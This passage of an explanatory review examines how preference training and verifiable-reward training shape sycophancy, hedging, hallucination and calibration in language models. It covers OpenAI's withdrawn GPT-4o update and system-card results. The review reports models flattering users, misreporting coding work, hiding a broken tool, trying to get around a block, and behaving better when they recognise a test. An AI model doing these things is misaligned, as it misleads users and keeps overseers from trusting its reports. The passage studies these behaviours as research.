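The third correction, CDPO, needs no separate reward model. It adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the ordinary DPO loss, with β log(π/π₀) in place of R. Leng and colleagues applied it to models already trained with DPO. As a control, they trained the same models further with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The ECE and accuracy below are for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, again without reasoning.

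| | Mistral 7B: ECE | Mistral 7B: accuracy | Mistral 7B: Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B: ECE | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.29 | 61.8% | 13.4 | 0.61 | 35.3% | 15.9 |
| More DPO | 0.21 | 64.9% | 14.3 | 0.56 | 38.6% | 15.2 |
| CDPO | 0.10 | 66.1% | 15.9 | 0.40 | 39.3% | 14.7 |

For Mistral, calibration and chat quality both improved. But the additional data alone lowered expected calibration error from 0.29 to 0.21, so the confidence terms account only for the further drop to 0.10. For Llama, calibration improved but the Arena-Hard score fell by 1.2 points.

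CDPO also raised Mistral's average AUROC over the six datasets from 0.55 to 0.61, so it improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as well as the average level of confidence. Calibration was worse on the easy science questions, which Mistral got right 89% of the time. ECE there was 0.10, compared with 0.01 after more ordinary DPO, probably because Mistral had become underconfident on questions it could answer.

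In all three methods, a "good" answer is one that people or a reward model preferred. If a false answer persuades raters, these corrections will train the model to state it with high confidence.

### Hedging in words

People rarely ask a model for a numerical confidence level, so phrases such as "I think" and "I'm certain" matter more in everyday use. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) tested nine chat models from 2023 on 284 MMLU questions. Their answers seldom included such phrases unless the prompt asked for them. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. The hedges were therefore informative, even though the confident answers were wrong almost half the time.

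Leaving out a hedge can also make an answer sound certain to users. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look it up. Participants relied on plain openings about 90% of the time, as often as on openings that expressed certainty, and on hedged ones only about 10% of the time.

Overconfidence also had lasting effects. In a second experiment, people played 50 rounds and were told after each choice whether it was right. The assistant confidently gave five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, then hedged every wrong answer and no right ones in the other 30. They made the right choice in 86% of those later rounds, compared with 98% for another group whose assistant had started by hedging five right answers.

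To find out where the models' confidence came from, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2. The pretrained versions, and the GPT-3 version that had only SFT after pretraining, hedged more often than they expressed certainty. The RLHF versions expressed certainty more often than they hedged.

In the human preference data that Zhou and colleagues analyzed, raters disliked hedging but didn't favor expressions of certainty, so a plain answer was the safest choice. Hedges were more common in rejected answers (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%), and in direct comparisons raters preferred hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The analysis didn't control for correctness, however, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse.

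A reward model trained on these data gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. It is odd to score openings that contain no answer, but newer tests with complete answers found the same bias.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested that reward model and four newer ones by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five, including the newer ones, preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

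It may be fairly easy to reduce, though. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues averaged the internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction that represents hedging. They then removed each activation's component along this direction before the model computed its score. Each model then preferred the direct version when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when it hadn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

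A similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence worked less reliably. For one reward model, it raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For the best-calibrated reward model, the correction at full strength lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so developers would have to tune the strength for each model. The hedging result is also about how reward models rank answers, and it is not yet known whether a language model trained with the corrected reward would hedge at the right times.

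Other recent work trains models to hedge or measures what their hedges mean. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier research found models' hedges often didn't match their internal confidence. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of how much confidence different hedges convey, which researchers can use to convert an answer's wording into a confidence score.

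*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to match a model's stated confidence to its internal confidence. The method samples several answers to estimate the model's confidence in each claim, adds a hedge that fits, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The hedges then reflect the model's semantic confidence, so if preference training has inflated that confidence, they will be too weak.

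*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) instead ties the reward to correctness. A correct answer earns 5 points, or 3.5 if the model marks it as uncertain. A wrong answer loses 2 points, or none if marked. The model therefore scores best on average by marking any answer with less than a 57% chance of being right.

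## Do assistants in use today show the same pattern?

Most controlled experiments on preference training use small open models. The assistants in everyday use are far larger, and their developers combine many kinds of reward and seldom release intermediate versions from training. The best-documented failure in these assistants is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew within a week of releasing it.

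### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early use had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

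OpenAI trains these models with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

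The closed-form solution for RLHF shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up to a large one. Suppose that the mix of rewards scores agreement with a false claim 0.5 points below a correction, and that three changes each move the gap by 0.2 points in favor of agreement. Any one of them leaves agreement 0.3 points behind, but all three put it 0.1 points ahead. If the model agreed 30% of the time before reinforcement learning and β is 0.1, it ends up agreeing 0.3% of the time with none of the changes, 2% with any one of them and 54% with all three. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen almost nothing. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and real effects needn't add up so neatly.)

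OpenAI's offline tests of the combined update, which used fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and seemed to like it. That test had little chance of catching the sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which was largely what the new reward already measured.

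The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, though the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned to let volunteers take part in an early test phase and to collect feedback in a way that gives more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

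OpenAI's explanation fits the covariance account of sycophancy well, but the company didn't publish results for the same update without the thumbs-up reward. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's judgment of how much that reward contributed.

### How people respond to sycophantic advice

The users in the A/B test may have been typical. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what happens when people ask an assistant for personal advice and it takes their side. This is a broader kind of sycophancy than endorsing a false claim, because such questions often have no answer that anyone can look up.

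Researchers measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher, which appears to mean percentage points. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also affirmed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about lying, forgery and other harmful behavior.

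The rates for general requests and for harmful behavior leave out answers that took no clear side, so they overstate how often a user would run into open endorsement. Such answers were common. For the general requests, the median model took a clear side in only 885 answers. The models are also old. Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they tested them between March and August 2025, and that the GPT-4o version dated from November 2024. That version predates the withdrawn update and had been in use for months without a comparable scandal.

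Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such answers affect the people who read them. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. Readers had judged the writers of all four posts to be in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

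| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

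People who got the supportive version also trusted the model more. In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got criticism.

Neither a warm, chatty tone nor the supposed source of the answers made a significant difference to how much they changed people's judgment of the conflict. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated it more highly, but it influenced them no more than it influenced those who thought an AI had written it. Labeling advice as AI-generated therefore probably won't protect people from its influence.

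The experiments had no neutral version for comparison, so the ratings can't show whether people liked support, disliked criticism, or both. In the live chat, the critical model disapproved of everyone, including participants who had done nothing wrong and had good reason to rate it poorly. The first two experiments avoid this problem because readers had already found the writers at fault, and the gap in rated quality was larger there. The behavioral results come mostly from asking people, shortly after a single conversation, what they would do.

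### What follows for training on approval

If a company trains a model on its users' approval, the reward will probably reflect some of this preference. The ratings differed by less than a point, but earlier sections showed that strong optimization can turn a slight preference into consistent behavior.

One weakness of thumbs-up data is that ChatGPT users normally see only one answer, so they can't discover that they would have preferred another. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study, by contrast, saw a sycophantic answer next to a well-explained correction, and usually chose the correction. When ChatGPT users ask about a falling-out with a friend or relative, they also rate advice about their own conduct before they have talked to that person, who doesn't get to rate it.

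Collecting the feedback later may not be enough. In all three experiments, people said they were more likely to return to the supportive model. A developer who measures long-term satisfaction by whether users return will therefore still reward sycophancy. The developer would instead have to ask people weeks later how the advice turned out, or get a verdict from someone with no stake in the dispute. Asking users whether the model is sycophantic also won't work well, because many participants described the supportive model as objective, fair or honest.

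Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem and suggest that regulators require tests before release. The GPT-4o episode partly supports their conclusion, because OpenAI launched the update based on users' approval. But OpenAI also says user feedback was one of the signals that led it to withdraw the update after a few days. People seem to notice and object to blatant flattery, while the milder kind that Cheng and colleagues measured in the older GPT-4o can persist.

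### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a long report, called a system card, with each major model, and these reports now include many more honesty tests than they did in early 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On real conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, Astra made substantially fewer errors and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed web search and the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as Astra.

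Sycophancy gets less attention. OpenAI's card has sections on hallucinations, deception and several other kinds of misbehavior, but its chapters on model safety and alignment have none on sycophancy. Astra did improve on the health chapter's test of emotional reliance in long simulated conversations. In 2025 OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a research topic that wasn't yet part of its release process, so the process has changed at least in this area.

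Anthropic reports on sycophancy more directly, though often in words rather than numbers. It describes sycophancy and hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but it also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging. This suggests that developers can overcorrect when they train a model not to flatter.

Secondary sources give more of the companies' numbers. Aigazine reports OpenAI's error rates for the GPT-5 series. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, cover Anthropic's models from spring 2026. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) covers the company's models from June.

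| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a major factual error | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 8.8% | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 5.8% |
| Short factual questions answered correctly (SimpleQA Verified) | Claude Opus 4.6: about 46% | Claude Mythos Preview: 70.2% |
| False premises rejected | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 80.0% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Claude Opus 4.5: 95.4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 95.4% |
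| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |

The row on false premises is the closest to a measure of sycophantic agreement, and it improved least of the Claude scores that changed. Mythos Preview answered about 24 percentage points more of the factual questions than Opus 4.6 but rejected only 4 points more of the false premises, and it still accepted one in five. Some of those failures may be due to ignorance rather than deference, but ignorance should cause fewer failures in a model that can answer so many more factual questions. Opus 4.7, released in the same month, scored 77.2% on false premises.

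The MASK score looks like a big improvement over early 2025, when Ren and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases. If Anthropic scores the test the same way, 95.4% means a lying rate of under 5%. But the test is public, so developers have had time to train models on similar questions, even if they didn't use the test's own.

The error rates for OpenAI's models depend heavily on whether the model can search the web. GPT-5.2's rate is 5.8% with browsing and 10.9% without it. That difference, which involves no change in training, is larger than the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

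Newer models have also sometimes done worse. GPT-5.1 Thinking made major errors more often than GPT-5 Thinking, whose rate was 7.3%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because in some cases it more readily followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failed coding work twice as often as another model in OpenAI's tests. Owen notes that the headline finding doesn't name the other model, so it is unclear how much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement the newer version lost.

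The Claude results above are for predecessors of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, so they don't show how Fable 5.2 behaves. There is less evidence for Google's models. The commentator Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's short report on Gemini 3 Pro, a predecessor of Gemini 4, described many tests without giving the results. Without those results, we can't tell whether Gemini became more or less honest between versions.

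### An outside check on guessing

None of these figures measures calibration in the strict sense, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no such measurement in any of the nine reports they reviewed. The closest measure for a recent assistant comes from an independent test by the company Artificial Analysis. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in that test for recalling facts, but only 15th on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined or admitted ignorance.

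A model can become more reliable on average and still be poor at recognizing questions it should decline. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, answers 25 incorrectly and declines 5, while another answers 40 correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines 30. The first gives fewer wrong answers overall, but it guesses wrongly on 25 of the 30 questions it can't answer correctly (83%), while the second does so on 30 of 60 (50%). Fable 5's overall score, which balances average reliability with recognizing when to decline, was the best of any model in the test.

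The low rank gives users a reason to check answers on obscure subjects, where a confident tone is weak evidence that an answer is correct. It doesn't show that preference training made Fable 5 guess, because Artificial Analysis tested only the finished model.

### Who gets the credit for the improvement?

Almost none of the results in the system cards let outsiders isolate the effect of preference training either. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in much more than their preference training, as do any two versions of Claude, and large developers seldom publish results from just before and after that stage.

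The companies' own explanations point to training aimed at honesty. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would refine its training and its models' standing instructions to steer them away from sycophancy. It attributes Astra's better behavior to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also had Astra work through many examples of how its published principles apply in practice, and penalized cheating and unauthorized actions during training. Anthropic scores its models on how well they follow a written constitution, with honesty as one of 15 dimensions, and runs automated audits that track sycophancy separately.

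If these explanations are right, the improvement shows that a developer can counteract a bias in the preferences by rewarding something else, not that ordinary preference data make a model more honest. This reading is plausible and fits OpenAI's remark that its primary reward had been keeping sycophancy down before the thumbs-up data weakened its influence. The system cards can't confirm it, because larger models, better search tools and more accurate graders would also reduce errors.

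OpenAI offers some evidence that the training did more than teach Astra to pass particular tests. It built several tests only after training had finished. In one, a second model blocks an action by the model being tested and tells it not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of cases and Astra in none. This test measures obedience to restrictions more than honesty towards users.

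A model may still behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI warns about this in the card, and says that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. Many of the tests are also deliberately difficult, so error rates in ordinary use could be higher or lower. The results are best used to compare models under the same artificial conditions, and even a tenfold difference between models could be much smaller, or larger, in ordinary conversations.

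## Does rewarding correct answers, or calibrated confidence, solve the problem?

Preference training can reward false answers when the judge can't tell them from true ones. On questions with a known answer, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a check against that answer, giving 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else. The model then has no incentive to sound convincing, but it does have an incentive to guess, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know."

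### Why a right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing

If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is p, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Even a guess with a 0.1% chance of being right therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance. The reward is also the same whether the model presents its guess as a guess or as a fact.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, however uncertain the model is. They think this is why models still make things up after post-training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

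Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but developers compare models by benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for that answer. Benchmark scores affect models through developers' choices, but in RLVR the same scoring is the reward, so it trains the model directly.

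OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5 Thinking mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer would give it −51 per 100 questions, compared with −4 for GPT-5 Thinking mini.

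(Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model that never makes things up must be poorly calibrated, which sounds odd. They mean that its probabilities no longer match those of its training text. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates is well calibrated, since each date has a confidence of 0.3% and is right 0.3% of the time, but nearly every answer it gives is false. Some loss of calibration in a model's probabilities may therefore come from a useful habit of declining to answer.)

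### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

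The later version of the paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests this on four leading models from 2025, again with SimpleQA. It also tests a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The arrows in the table show how this check changed the average score.

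| | Accuracy | Wrong answers cost 1 point | Same penalty, stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced accuracy for every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the check, most of all for Grok 4. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, and would have done better by declining every question. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on these scores. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold.

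Other papers put a penalty into the training reward itself. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With this reward, the model kept abstaining on some questions, whereas with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward it soon almost stopped abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining and finds that moderate values can greatly reduce wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

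*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which a fixed reward of this kind can make a model abstain on everything early in training. This happens because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, answering wrongly six times and abstaining twice. The abstentions score 1.73 standard deviations above average whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9, because the division removes the size of the gap between the rewards for abstaining and for a wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the model to abstain on any question it can't yet answer. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward, and the model has nothing left to learn from.

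### What RLVR does to confidence

In Damani and colleagues' RLVR run on HotpotQA, ECE fell only because accuracy rose. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in the answer-token probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with SFT and with GRPO, on 500 examples per task. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models on CommonsenseQA, and the last column is again accuracy plus ECE.

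| | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before this training | 67.5% | 0.299 | 97.4% |
| 1.7B, SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 | 75.9% |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 98.1% |
| 8B, before this training | 80.5% | 0.168 | 97.3% |
| 8B, SFT | 81.3% | 0.060 | 87.3% |
| 8B, GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 98.6% |

GRPO made the models more accurate but left them about as overconfident as before. SFT lowered their confidence, including on two datasets that weren't part of the training.

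The comparison isn't quite even, because the SFT models answered at once and the GRPO models reasoned first. Once a model's reasoning has settled on option B, the token "B" is nearly certain, even if the reasoning was poor. Yaldiz and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis after sampling 64 answers per question from the starting models and finding no calibrated ones that training could have reinforced. They instead adjusted the probability of the answer token directly during training, which lowered ECE by up to 9 percentage points at about the same accuracy.

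RLVR can also make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. To exclude improvements that come only from higher accuracy, they calculated a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

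However, RLVR doesn't erase all information about which answers are right. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model in three ways on the same mixture of mathematics problems. They calculated confidence from how strongly the model favored particular next tokens, and measured it before and after reasoning. The first column of the table shows how well confidence before reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. The other columns show the accuracy of answers chosen by vote among many attempts, first using all attempts and then using only the most confident 10%.

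| | AUROC before reasoning | All attempts vote | Most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.320 is well below chance, so before reasoning, the RLVR model tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail. After reasoning, its confidence was the only one of the three that improved the vote. Li and colleagues found that this confidence becomes informative once the model has committed to an approach. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so the exact figures are uncertain. The study measured how well confidence ranks problems and attempts, not whether it is too high.

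### Paying for accurate confidence

Since a right-or-wrong reward takes no account of confidence, Damani and colleagues added a term that does. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, analyzes its own uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

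p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. Because p² is larger for answers more likely to be right, the model should also pick the answer with the highest p. At p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. At p = 0.1, stating 10% earns 0.01 on average and stating 100% loses 0.80.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, can be exploited this way.

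Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, an answer given with confidence q receives a reward of 1 + log q if it is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. A surely wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, receives an average of 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −0.19. A deliberate error therefore receives a higher reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds the 1 point given for a correct answer.

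### Does it work?

Damani and colleagues started from a pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and everyday knowledge.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
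|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR gave up 0.9 points of accuracy and almost eliminated the calibration error (ECE). On the other datasets, RLVR raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy barely changed. This is the clearest evidence against RLVR, because a change in accuracy can't be masking a change in confidence. RLCR lowered ECE from 0.40 to 0.21, which is still high, and raised AUROC. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

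Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long.

A second experiment, on mathematics, gave similar results. RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and had a lower ECE (0.10 against 0.26). Adding a short round of SFT on examples of uncertainty analysis lowered RLCR's ECE to 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

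### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that RLCR's two goals conflict during training, even if the same answer is best for both. In an overconfident model, the answers with the highest confidence are usually the most likely to be right. Training for accuracy makes those answers more common, which raises average confidence, but calibration requires average confidence to fall. However, in their proof they treat accuracy as fixed when working out what calibration requires. Training actually raises accuracy, which itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the two goals must conflict, though they can.

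Their alternative, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward changes only its own part of the output. DCPO compares the stated confidence with both the single answer's result and the share of correct answers among all attempts at the question. If five of eight attempts succeed, that share is 5/8, which is a much steadier target than a single answer's 0 or 1. Across five mathematics tests, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy, beat RLCR's by 4.3%, and lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

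Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) didn't find the loss of accuracy in a later comparison, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the same model with both methods and tested it on eight mathematics and eight general datasets. CalibSFT is their own addition.

| | Math: accuracy | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | General: accuracy | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
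|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.78 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.71 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.85 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.73 |

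Here RLCR was slightly more accurate than RLVR, and neither RLCR nor DCPO was clearly better than the other. Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained for reasoning, unlike the model that Damani and colleagues started from, so RLCR can also reduce overconfidence that remains after earlier post-training.

### Models that only ever say 95%

Wang and colleagues found a more serious obstacle. A model can learn to give a confidence of 30% only if it sometimes does so during training, and finished models hardly ever give one that low. In three open models, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers had high confidence too.

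Training provably pushes a model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer is right 30% of the time, and the model says "90%" 99 times out of 100 and "30%" once. On average, "30%" gets a clearly better Brier score, but the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model said each half of the time. In a group of eight attempts, "30%" has only an 8% chance of appearing at all.

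RLCR therefore mostly moved Qwen3-8B's confidence between a few high values. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not rise during training, although their final results show 0.82, up from 0.72 for the starting model.

CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target. The model learns to state its confidence from all of these answers, but it learns reasoning only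 from the right ones, to avoid reinforcing its mistakes.

This lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, without reducing average accuracy. CalibSFT alone lowered ECE on the general datasets from 0.469 to 0.255, but it also lowered AUROC there from 0.66 to 0.61.

### Forecasts and single events

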